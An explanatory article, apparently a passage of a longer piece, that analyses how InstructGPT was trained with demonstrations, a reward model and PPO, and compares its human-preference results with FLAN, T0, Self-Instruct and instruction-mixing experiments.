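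A model can get worse at predicting a labeler's exact words and still write better answers, so the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose the final supervised models. Because the reward model was trained on human rankings, those rankings influenced OpenAI's "supervised" baseline, but only through the choice of which version to keep.

The demonstrations were short. For labelers' own prompts, the median answer was 18 tokens and the average was 38. For customers' prompts, the median was 39 tokens and the average was 88. The few-shot prompts probably explain much of the difference, since the right answer to a tweet classification prompt is a single word.

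The demonstrations were not always well written. One published prompt is a request to explain, simply enough for a five-year-old, the lump people feel in their chest when anxious. The labeler answered in two sentences that mention the glottis, the vagus nerve and cortisol. A model that imitated this answer perfectly would be concise and informative, but it would not do what the user asked.

### Step 2: the reward model

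For each comparison prompt, a labeler saw four to nine answers, most of them from supervised models and some from models trained with PPO. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7, recorded faults such as invented facts, and then ranked them all. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts could provide about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers discarded ties.

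The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Instead of a probability for every possible next token, it outputs one number for a prompt and a complete answer. For a single ranking, the training loss is:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^{+}) - r_\theta(x, y^{-})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ is the answer the labeler preferred in a pair, $y^{-}$ is the other answer, and $r_\theta$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$. The fraction in front averages the loss over all the pairs. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert treats as the standard basis for reward models. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the labelers' choices.

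Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 1.5 and −0.5. The reward model has put B and C in the wrong order.

| Pair (preferred answer first) | Score difference | Probability of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A, D | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| B, C | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
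| B, D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| C, D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The average loss is 0.36, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave every answer the same score. The misordered pair accounts for almost half of the total, so training mostly pushes B's score up and C's down. Swapping those two scores would reduce the average to 0.28.

Only differences between scores affect this loss, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. OpenAI shifted the scores so that labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore means the reward model scored the answer higher than the average demonstration.

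The researchers found that they had to keep all the pairs from one ranking together. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model trained on the same answer in several separate updates and overfitted within a single pass over the data. Training on each ranking as a unit prevented this and took less compute, because the model had to process each answer only once.

OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because training a reward model at the larger size was sometimes unstable. The reward model started as a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already tuned on nine academic datasets, including BoolQ and OpenBookQA, both of which Google also used in its FLAN experiments. The researchers say this choice was mostly for historical reasons, and that plain GPT-3 worked about as well. In a separate test, reward models correctly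 predicted 72% of the choices made by labelers whose rankings they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another about as often.

### Step 3: reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last step, InstructGPT wrote answers to the 31,144 customer prompts and the reward model scored them. An answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earned this reward:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\ln p_\phi(y \mid x) - \ln p_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

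Training maximized the average reward plus a term for ordinary text:

$$J(\phi) = \overline{R(x,y)} + \gamma\,\overline{\ln p_\phi(z)}$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the probability under the model being trained, which has parameters $\phi$, and $p_0$ is the probability under the supervised model it started from. Bars denote averages, the first over customers' prompts and the model's own answers to them, and the second over passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data.

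The term multiplied by $\beta$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It lowers the reward when the model makes an answer much more probable than the supervised model did. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. If every token of a 20-token answer has become twice as probable, the penalty is $0.02 \times 20 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.28$. For a 200-token answer it is about 2.8, which could easily cancel a good score.

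The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the model being trained could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with $\beta$ at 2, a hundred times the chosen value.

The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Early versions trained without it had dropped in score on academic benchmarks such as SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension. Raising the KL penalty did not fix this, but mixing in pretraining text with $\gamma = 27.8$ reversed most of the drop. Labelers liked the answers about equally with or without this term, so it mainly protected benchmark scores.

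PPO makes the adjustments in small steps. In each round, the model answered 512 prompts, and another 6-billion-parameter network, which started as a copy of the reward model, estimated what score to expect. The algorithm then made the tokens of an answer more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round. Over 500 rounds, the model wrote 256,000 answers, or about eight for each prompt.

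OpenAI started PPO from a model trained for two epochs on the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The supervised baseline was a separate model, trained for 16 epochs. Comparing it with InstructGPT therefore does not show exactly the same model before and after reinforcement learning, although the researchers report that the choice of starting model had little effect on the results.

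Every training episode ended after one answer. A clarifying question could earn a reward if the reward model liked it as a reply, but not because it led to a better answer on the next turn. Most of the tuning cost was in this step: 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest model, compared with 4.9 for the supervised baseline and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.)

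OpenAI used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method for the versions it made the API default in January 2022. The published method therefore closely approximates how OpenAI trained the models customers used.

### How the data differed from FLAN's and T0's

| | FLAN | T0 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | Researchers, from 62 public datasets | Researchers, from public datasets with templates by 36 contributors | Labelers at first, then mostly customers |
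| Who wrote the answers | The datasets' creators and their sources | The datasets' creators and their sources | Labelers wrote demonstrations; models wrote the answers that labelers ranked |
| Number of examples | About 1.2 million | About 96 million (T0++) | 12,725 demonstrations, 33,207 rankings, 31,144 PPO prompts |
| Longest answer | 256 tokens | 256 tokens | About 1,000 tokens |
| What the researchers scored | Correct labels and overlap with reference texts | Correct choice from a list of options | Human preference between whole answers, plus benchmarks |

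The counts of FLAN and T0 examples come from Ouyang and colleagues. They differ from the 4.4 million and 12 million in the Flan Collection's table, probably because a dataset row can be counted either once or once per template. Twelve million rows with eight templates each would make 96 million examples. The academic collections were far larger than OpenAI's on any count. OpenAI had about one demonstration for every hundred FLAN examples.

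The answers used in supervised training differed less in length than the models' limits suggest. Most of OpenAI's demonstrations would have fitted easily within FLAN's 256-token limit. During PPO, though, InstructGPT could write much longer answers, and the reward model scored each answer as a whole.

Each project also tested its model on the kind of task it had trained it for, which favored that model. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on academic tasks and tested it on other academic tasks. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on customers' requests and tested it on requests from new customers, and most of the judges had also produced training data. To check whether using these judges had skewed the results, OpenAI hired other labelers who had produced none of the data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original judges. However, they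 were still judging responses to API customers' requests, which OpenAI had built the model to handle.

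## What happened when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data?

The original FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT have different base models, so comparing them directly would mix the effect of the tuning data with the effect of the base model. FLAN, for example, is more than ten times the size of T0. Even so, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that T0 did better than FLAN on two unseen datasets, about as well on two and worse on two.

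OpenAI removed this difference by tuning its own 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each group's data. Its labelers then compared the two models with InstructGPT on requests from API customers. Here, the names GPT-3-FLAN and GPT-3-T0 distinguish these models from the ones Google and BigScience built.

### How OpenAI trained the two models

Ouyang and colleagues trained each model on roughly a million examples. The T0++ collection was about 80 times the size of FLAN's, so they used only part of it to keep the amounts comparable. They showed each example only once, whereas the original projects had let examples repeat.

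During training, the researchers saved checkpoints (snapshots of the model) and used OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model to score each checkpoint's answers to a validation set of prompts. The scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so the researchers concluded that longer training was unlikely to help. The highest-scoring checkpoint for each collection had been trained on 896,000 examples.

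Too little training therefore can't explain a poor result. OpenAI's supervised baseline, the GPT-3 model it had tuned only on labelers' demonstrations, was trained on 12,725 examples 16 times each. That is about 204,000 examples counting repeats, less than a quarter of the number used to train GPT-3-FLAN. However, the plateau applies only to more data of the same kind, and new kinds of task might still have raised the score.

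Choosing checkpoints by reward model score was reasonably fair to the academic data, because it picked the version whose answers best matched the preferences of OpenAI's labelers. The researchers chose the supervised baseline the same way, but they tuned it more thoroughly. They tried five learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and several lengths of training for the baseline, compared with two learning rates each for GPT-3-FLAN and GPT-3-T0.

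### What the judges preferred

| Model A | Model B | How often judges preferred A |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-FLAN | Supervised baseline | 29.8% ± 2 |
| GPT-3-T0 | Supervised baseline | 26.8% ± 2 |
| InstructGPT | Supervised baseline | 73.4% ± 2 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3-FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3-T0 | 79% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with worked examples | 71% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | Plain GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |

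All the models in this table have 175 billion parameters. Labelers also rated answers on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-3-FLAN and GPT-3-T0 scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with worked examples.

The worked examples came from a small competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3, looking for text to put before a request that would make the model follow it. They kept the text that earned the highest reward model score. In these judges' ratings, training on a million academic examples improved GPT-3 about as much as an hour or two of careful prompt-writing.

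The most informative comparison is between GPT-3-FLAN and the supervised baseline, because they differed mainly in their training examples. Both started from GPT-3 and were trained by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the baseline about 70% of the time, so a large part of FLAN's disadvantage appears even without reinforcement learning or a different base model. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the requests and how much from the answers, because OpenAI's examples differed from FLAN's in both.

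A bigger base model would not easily have made up for weaker data. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3-FLAN performed about as well as GPT-3 with those examples, so the small InstructGPT might well have beaten it too, though OpenAI published no such comparison.

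### Was the academic data only "slightly worse"?

The supervised baseline won about seven in ten comparisons against GPT-3-FLAN, so "slightly worse", as Ouyang and colleagues describe GPT-3-FLAN and GPT-3-T0 in the paper's introduction, understates the gap. InstructGPT's lead over the baseline was only a little larger. The researchers also call the baseline a significant improvement over GPT-3 with worked examples, which performed about as well as GPT-3-FLAN.

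A win rate counts how often an answer is better, not by how much, so the baseline might have won most of its comparisons narrowly. That could justify the wording, but the same argument would apply equally to InstructGPT's lead over the baseline, which nobody calls slight.

The wording suggests that the choice of data made little difference and that reinforcement learning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues kept the phrase but dropped the FLAN and T0 win rates from the main text, so its readers are less likely to notice the problem.

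### Data or reinforcement learning?

We can try to estimate how much of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3-FLAN came from replacing the academic data with OpenAI's demonstrations, and how much came from then adding the reward model and PPO. The calculation below uses the paper's win rates but is not in the paper itself.

Percentages don't add up sensibly over two steps, since two wins of 70% can't make a win of 140%. Elo points, which come from chess ratings, are meant to add. If one model beats another with probability $p$, its lead is

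$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The baseline beat GPT-3-FLAN 70.2% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of $400 \log_{10}(0.702/0.298) \approx 149$ Elo points. For comparison, a 50% win rate corresponds to no lead, and a 75% win rate to a lead of about 191 points.

| | GPT-3-FLAN | GPT-3-T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's lead over this model | 149 | 175 |
| InstructGPT's lead over the baseline | 176 | 176 |
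| Sum of the two steps | 325 | 351 |
| InstructGPT win rate that the sum predicts | 87% | 88% |
| Observed InstructGPT win rate | 78% | 79% |
| Observed lead | 220 | 230 |

Together, the two steps predict a much larger lead than the direct comparisons found, and the paper's error margins are too small to explain the difference. Even if every FLAN figure were off by its full margin in the direction that most reduces the difference, the two steps would add up to about 291 points, against 263 for the direct comparison.

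Labelers preferred the supervised baseline to GPT-3 with worked examples, so InstructGPT should have won more often against GPT-3 with worked examples than against the baseline. It won less often, 71% of the time compared with 73.4%.

Elo leads add up only if a single number can describe how good each model is, and it can't when the gaps between models are larger on some requests than on others. For example, the three models might do equally well on half of all requests, while on the other half the baseline beats GPT-3-FLAN 90% of the time and InstructGPT beats the baseline 96% of the time. If Elo leads add up within that second half, InstructGPT beats GPT-3-FLAN there more than 99% of the time. Over all requests, the baseline would then beat GPT-3-FLAN 70% of the time, InstructGPT would beat the baseline 73% of the time, and InstructGPT would beat GPT-3-FLAN 75% of the time. Adding the Elo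 leads implied by the first two averages would give 86% for the third. Something like this may have happened in OpenAI's test, since some customers did ask for classification or short answers, which the academic data covers well.

Judges' preferences can also be inconsistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models using language models as judges. In the overall results, A's lead over C didn't always match what A's lead over B and B's lead over C implied, though there were no cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. On single instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in about 4% to 8% of cases. OpenAI's judges were people, so these rates may not carry over. But Elo ratings for language models are often criticized for assuming consistent preferences, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled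 Token Generation* (2025) uses plain win rates, which don't need that assumption.

The data's share of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3-FLAN therefore depends on which measurement one starts from. If PPO contributed its full 176 points, the data accounts for the remaining 44 of the observed 220, or 20%. If the data contributed its full 149 points, it accounts for 68%. These figures don't give an exact share, but they support the conclusion that both steps were large, because OpenAI measured each one directly.

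The second step changed the data as well as the algorithm. It added the labelers' rankings and used far more customer prompts than the demonstrations had included. Some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from training on more realistic requests.

### How far the test favored OpenAI's models

OpenAI's test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. A later experiment gives an idea of how much this can raise a model's results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit any prompt they like and vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, but took 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from the Arena. On 500 held-out Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the copies' win rates against a fixed opponent were 23.5%, 42.7%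 and 49.9%. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the copy trained without Arena data scored 66.5%, and the other two scored slightly lower, at 64.4% and 65.9%.

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 204 Elo points, which is more than the supervised baseline's lead over GPT-3-FLAN, so an advantage of this kind could in principle explain the entire gap. The baseline's advantage was probably smaller, because labelers had invented most of the prompts it trained on. The Arena data may also have contained better answers, in which case 204 points overstates the benefit of familiar prompts alone.

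A model that has learned to handle customers' requests is more useful to those customers, so its advantage on a test made of such requests is real. Those requests also resemble what people want from an assistant much more than benchmark questions do. It is less certain that the advantage extends to other users. A test on requests from people who had never used OpenAI's API would have been fairer to FLAN and T0, but OpenAI didn't run one.

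OpenAI ran two checks on its main results, but the published results of both leave out GPT-3-FLAN and GPT-3-T0. In one, labelers who had produced no training data judged the answers. The other used prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, because prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 stayed about the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. Many of the prompts written for GPT-3 were texts to continue rather than instructions. Google's experiments had found that instruction tuning helped little on such tasks, so GPT-3-FLAN might not have gained much from being tested on these prompts.

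It is also hard to tell what the labelers disliked. They recorded specific faults for the other models, such as how often a model made things up on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (41% of the time for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT). OpenAI published no such breakdown for GPT-3-FLAN or GPT-3-T0, whose answers may have been too short, wrong or beside the point. Ouyang and colleagues blame the requests in the academic data, which they consider too uniform and too limited to tasks that can be graded automatically. But the example answers in the training data differed too, so the requests may not be the only cause.

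### InstructGPT on academic benchmarks

InstructGPT looks much less impressive on the kind of test that Google and BigScience used. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. Scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. The translation scores are BLEU, and the last two rows give the percentage of correct choices.

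| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with worked examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with worked examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
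| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

On DROP without worked examples, InstructGPT scored little more than half as high as GPT-3. Reinforcement learning can't be the main cause of the drop, because the supervised baseline had already dropped almost as far. With four worked examples in the prompt, the baseline recovered completely and InstructGPT recovered almost completely.

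This pattern suggests that the models could still find many of the answers but no longer gave them in the form that scores well on the benchmark. For example, the expected answer to a DROP question about which age group had the second most people is "25 to 44". A full sentence containing those words gets only about half the credit for word overlap, although a person might prefer it. Worked examples show the model that a bare phrase is enough. The loss in translation is harder to explain this way, since it remained even with 15 examples in the prompt.

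InstructGPT improved on HellaSwag and RTE, so human feedback didn't lower every benchmark score. A full reverse of OpenAI's experiment would also need scores for GPT-3-FLAN and GPT-3-T0 on the same benchmarks, which the paper doesn't report. Those two models would have had their own advantage on some of the benchmarks from their training data, since FLAN's includes DROP.

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax", and later researchers have found that its size depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that reinforcement learning preserved older abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the original model. In OpenAI's experiment, PPO alone lost far more on SQuAD than the supervised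 baseline did, but those two models had not learned equally well, since labelers much preferred the PPO model's answers.

The alignment tax still occurs. In one experiment in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a full set of human comparisons about helpfulness raised its alignment score from 61.6 to 65.4 but lowered its average on five benchmarks from 76.9 to 71.5, with the largest drop on a test of following precise instructions. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a training run in which alignment-focused examples replaced 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The resulting model matched or beat a model trained on the ordinary mixture with the same amount of computation in every capability test the researchers ran, including graduate-level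 science questions and software engineering.

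## Did the academic collections contain the wrong kinds of request?

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why InstructGPT beat GPT-3-FLAN and GPT-3-T0, both about the requests in the academic data. First, research datasets favor tasks that a program can score, mainly classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the inputs in research datasets are not varied enough to match the range of things users ask about.

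Having too few tasks is a separate problem from having the wrong kinds, since a collection could contain thousands of tasks that are all the wrong kind. OpenAI did not test either explanation by itself. Ouyang and colleagues still saw value in academic tasks, and expected the most broadly capable instruction-following model to learn from both those tasks and the prompts submitted to OpenAI's API.

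The figures of 18% and 57% show a mismatch between research tasks and customers' requests, but it would take an experiment that changes the requests to show that the mismatch made GPT-3-FLAN worse.

### What people ask chatbots

OpenAI's early API customers were a small and unusual group, but much larger samples now exist. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used language models to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by topic. OpenAI has since published monthly figures, each based on a million messages. The September 2026 shares below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), except the figure for information seeking, one message in five, which comes from *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026).

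| Topic | Share of messages | What it includes | Nearest tasks in FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | None close |
| Writing | 21.4% | Editing, emails, translation, summaries, fiction | Translation, summarization, reversed tasks such as writing a film review |
| Seeking information | About 20% | Facts, products, recipes | Question answering |
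| Multimedia | 8.8% | Creating and analyzing images | None |
| Technical help | 4.6% | Programming, calculation, data analysis | No programming |

None of the 24 detailed categories that Chatterji and colleagues used covers labeling a text, which FLAN's sentiment, entailment and paraphrase tasks require. Still, the overlap is larger than OpenAI's early figures suggest. About two thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarize or otherwise rework text, usually the user's own. If we count these and all requests for information, roughly a third of current messages resemble a task in the academic collections.

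That count is generous, because the resemblance is often loose. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a runner who might ask for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times or for a training plan suited to their own fitness. FLAN's question-answering tasks prepare a model for the first request but hardly for the second. Health questions have the same problem. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million conversations that American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026, health was the largest of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten. Users ask a question in four out of five of these conversations, but people describing their own situation rarely ask one with a single stored correct answer.

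The mix of requests also depends on who is asking. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it. This may partly explain why generation was so prominent among API customers, many of whom were trying out commercial uses. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent, so it probably understates technical use. By contrast, The Decoder reports that coding was the top use of Anthropic's Claude.ai in February 2026, at 35%.

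The Claude data also support OpenAI's point about variety. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% three months earlier, and Anthropic (2026) says its users' requests have diversified. A training set built around those ten tasks would miss about four fifths of that traffic.

Today's requests are a guide to what an assistant has to handle, but they partly reflect what people have learned to expect from chatbots, so nobody could have collected the same mix in 2021.

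### How GPT-3 wrote its own training data

*SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) compared different sets of requests on the same base model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It tuned one copy on 50,000 examples from T0's training data, another on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and a third on about 52,000 instructions that untuned GPT-3 had written.

The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks without consulting existing datasets. Each had an instruction and one example, and only 25 were classification tasks. The seeds formed a pool, which grew by repeating these steps:

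1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier. It presents them as a list from "Task 1" to "Task 8", and GPT-3 continues with Task 9 and so on.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, after seeing 31 labeled examples.
3. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and then an answer. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to match. Otherwise the inputs tend towards one label. For example, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences for a task about detecting grammar errors.
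4. The program discards unsuitable material. It drops an instruction if its ROUGE-L overlap with any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more, or if it mentions things like images that the model can't process. It also removes duplicate examples and those that give different answers to the same input. The remaining tasks join the pool.

The first step puts to use the base model's habit of responding to a question with more questions.

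The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples and cost about $600 in API fees. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks. One of the other outputs is a letter from a pet complaining that its owner has become less affectionate. The answers averaged only 19 words.

One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks, but only 58% of the answers to be correct and acceptable. Only 54% of the examples were valid in every part. If accuracy mattered most, models trained on this data should have performed much worse than models trained on the academic collections, whose answers came from established datasets.

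### Two tests with different winners

Wang and colleagues tuned all three copies through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with the same settings and two passes over the data. They also tested a model trained on both the GPT-3-written data and Super-NaturalInstructions. They compared these models with text-davinci-001, the first InstructGPT engine, which OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations without PPO.

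The first test used 119 research tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions that the models had not trained on, with 100 examples each. For the second, some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions on subjects such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. The format also varied, so a good answer might be a table, code or a list. Human raters sorted each model's answers into four levels, from satisfying to irrelevant or invalid. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's chart. "Acceptable" combines the top two levels, satisfying answers and those with minor flaws.

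| What GPT-3 was tuned on | Research tasks (ROUGE-L) | Satisfying | Acceptable | Irrelevant or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 0% | 0.4% | 74% |
| T0 data | 37.9 | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 29% | 41% | 27% |
| Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 44% | 64% | 10% |
| Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 | 33% | 54% | 12% |
| OpenAI's demonstrations (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 | 51% | 69% | 7% |

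The T0-data model was only two points behind the Self-Instruct model and three behind OpenAI's engine on the research tasks, but it gave an acceptable answer to the user-style instructions less than half as often as either. The Self-Instruct model came within five points of OpenAI's engine on that measure.

The results of the two tests differ even more clearly for the Super-NaturalInstructions model. It beat OpenAI's engine by almost nine points on research tasks, where it had the advantage of training on the same style of instruction, but trailed by 27 points on the user-style test.

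Adding academic data to the Self-Instruct data also raised the research score by about 12 points but cut the share of acceptable answers from 64% to 54%. The academic examples therefore seem to have weakened good behavior that the model had learned from the Self-Instruct data.

Members of the research team wrote the 252 instructions, so the set was not a neutral sample of what the public wants. Two of those members rated the models' answers, which appeared in random order, without knowing which model had produced each one. They agreed well on which answers were acceptable (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The published figures come from one rater, but the other's ratings showed the same trends.

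Blind rating doesn't remove the advantage of having similar people write the seeds and the test. Wang and colleagues measured how much each test instruction overlapped with the most similar seed. The average ROUGE-L was 0.34 for the user-style instructions and 0.21 for the research tasks. The Self-Instruct model may therefore have had an advantage on the user-style test, as the Super-NaturalInstructions model did on the research tasks. But OpenAI's engine, which had no such connection to the team, also beat both academic models easily on the user-style test.

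### The kind of request and the number of requests

The Self-Instruct data differed from the academic collections in the kinds of task and the number of different instructions. Another experiment helps separate the effects of these two differences. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on smaller parts of their data, starting with only the 175 seeds, and had people rate the answers to the same 252 instructions.

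The model trained on the seeds alone gave satisfying answers 31.0% of the time, slightly more than the 29% for the model trained on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and well above the 17% for the model trained on T0's data. The number of tasks can't explain the seeds' better result, since there were only 175 of them and Super-NaturalInstructions has many more. The seeds probably did better because they resembled the test requests and because people had written suitable answers to them.

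Expanding the seeds to the full 52,000 instructions raised the share of satisfying answers from 31.0% to 44.4%, though almost all the gain came within the first 16,000. More varied requests probably explain much of this rise, because the added examples were less accurate than the seeds. But each increase added more examples as well as new kinds of task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

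These results give some support to both of OpenAI's complaints. A few suitable requests worked as well as a huge number of academic ones, and adding thousands more suitable ones helped further. The comparison between the academic collections also supports both complaints. The model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has far more tasks than T0's data, did better than T0 on user-style requests but worse than the Self-Instruct model.

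### Mixing academic tasks with chat data

If academic collections only lacked some kinds of request, adding those kinds should fix the problem. In *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on combinations of three datasets, using 20,000 examples each from P3, Alpaca and CodeAlpaca. Alpaca is a general collection that Stanford researchers made by using a later InstructGPT model to write the data, following a version of the Self-Instruct method. CodeAlpaca contains only programming tasks.

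P3 consists mostly of five types of task, including question answering and classification. Alpaca's instructions, by contrast, use more than a thousand main verbs, most commonly "generate", "create" and "describe".

GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 1,180 requests on eight qualities, such as completeness, factual accuracy and readability. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter models' average score out of 100, their average on six academic benchmarks, and the percentage of programming problems they solved at the first attempt.

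| Tuning data | Chat score | Academic benchmarks | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 58.8 | 15.4 |
| P3 | 47.8 | 61.1 | 0.3 |
| Alpaca | 64.0 | 61.0 | 15.1 |
| CodeAlpaca | 62.4 | 60.7 | 17.9 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 8.3 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 65.6 | 59.5 | 17.1 |
| All three | 61.4 | 61.0 | 20.2 |

The P3 model was by far the worst at chat, and its ability to write programs almost disappeared. Adding Alpaca recovered most of the lost chat score, but the mixture still scored three points below Alpaca alone, even though it contained just as many Alpaca examples. The 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, with 60.6 for Alpaca alone and 58.2 for the mixture. Self-Instruct reported a similar result from adding Super-NaturalInstructions.

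A developer who wanted a chatbot had little reason to accept that loss. At 7 billion parameters, P3 beat Alpaca by 1.3 points on the academic benchmarks, and at 13 billion the difference was only 0.1. But the mixtures contained as many examples from P3 as from Alpaca. A small share of academic data could be harmless or useful, and later developers have used FLAN in roughly that way.

CodeAlpaca's result counts against the view that the requests were the main problem. Its requests are all about programming, so they are narrower than P3's, yet training on them alone gave a general chat score of 62.4, nearly as high as Alpaca's and almost 15 points above P3's. If a broad range of requests were essential, a model trained only on programming exercises should have scored poorly. The researchers conclude that programming data alone doesn't notably improve chat, but their figures suggest that it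 works much better than academic data.

Unlike P3, CodeAlpaca and Alpaca take their answers from an OpenAI model that already behaved like an assistant. The scores for individual qualities fit the explanation that the models differ because of the answers they were trained on. The 13-billion-parameter P3 model apparently reasoned not much worse than the Alpaca model, scoring 49.4 against 53.6 for logical correctness, but its answers left out much more, scoring 28.2 against 47.6 for completeness.

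### Changing the requests also changes the answers

None of these comparisons changed the requests without also changing the answers. When Self-Instruct replaced T0's tasks with ones GPT-3 had invented, it also replaced "yes", "no" and other labels with letters, lists and explanations. Its result does rule out the idea that the model needs answers from a more capable teacher, because GPT-3 wrote the training answers itself. But the form of the answers could still have mattered, and GPT-3 had human-written examples of that form to copy.

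Another test in the same paper kept the generated instructions and inputs but had a later engine, text-davinci-003, rewrite the answers. GPT-3 tuned on this version gave satisfying answers to 54.4% of the 252 user-style instructions, up from 44.4%. Errors in the original data therefore lowered performance, even though its requests were good enough to make up for them in the comparison with the academic collections. Better answers added ten points, nearly as many as the 13 gained by expanding 175 seed tasks to 52,000.

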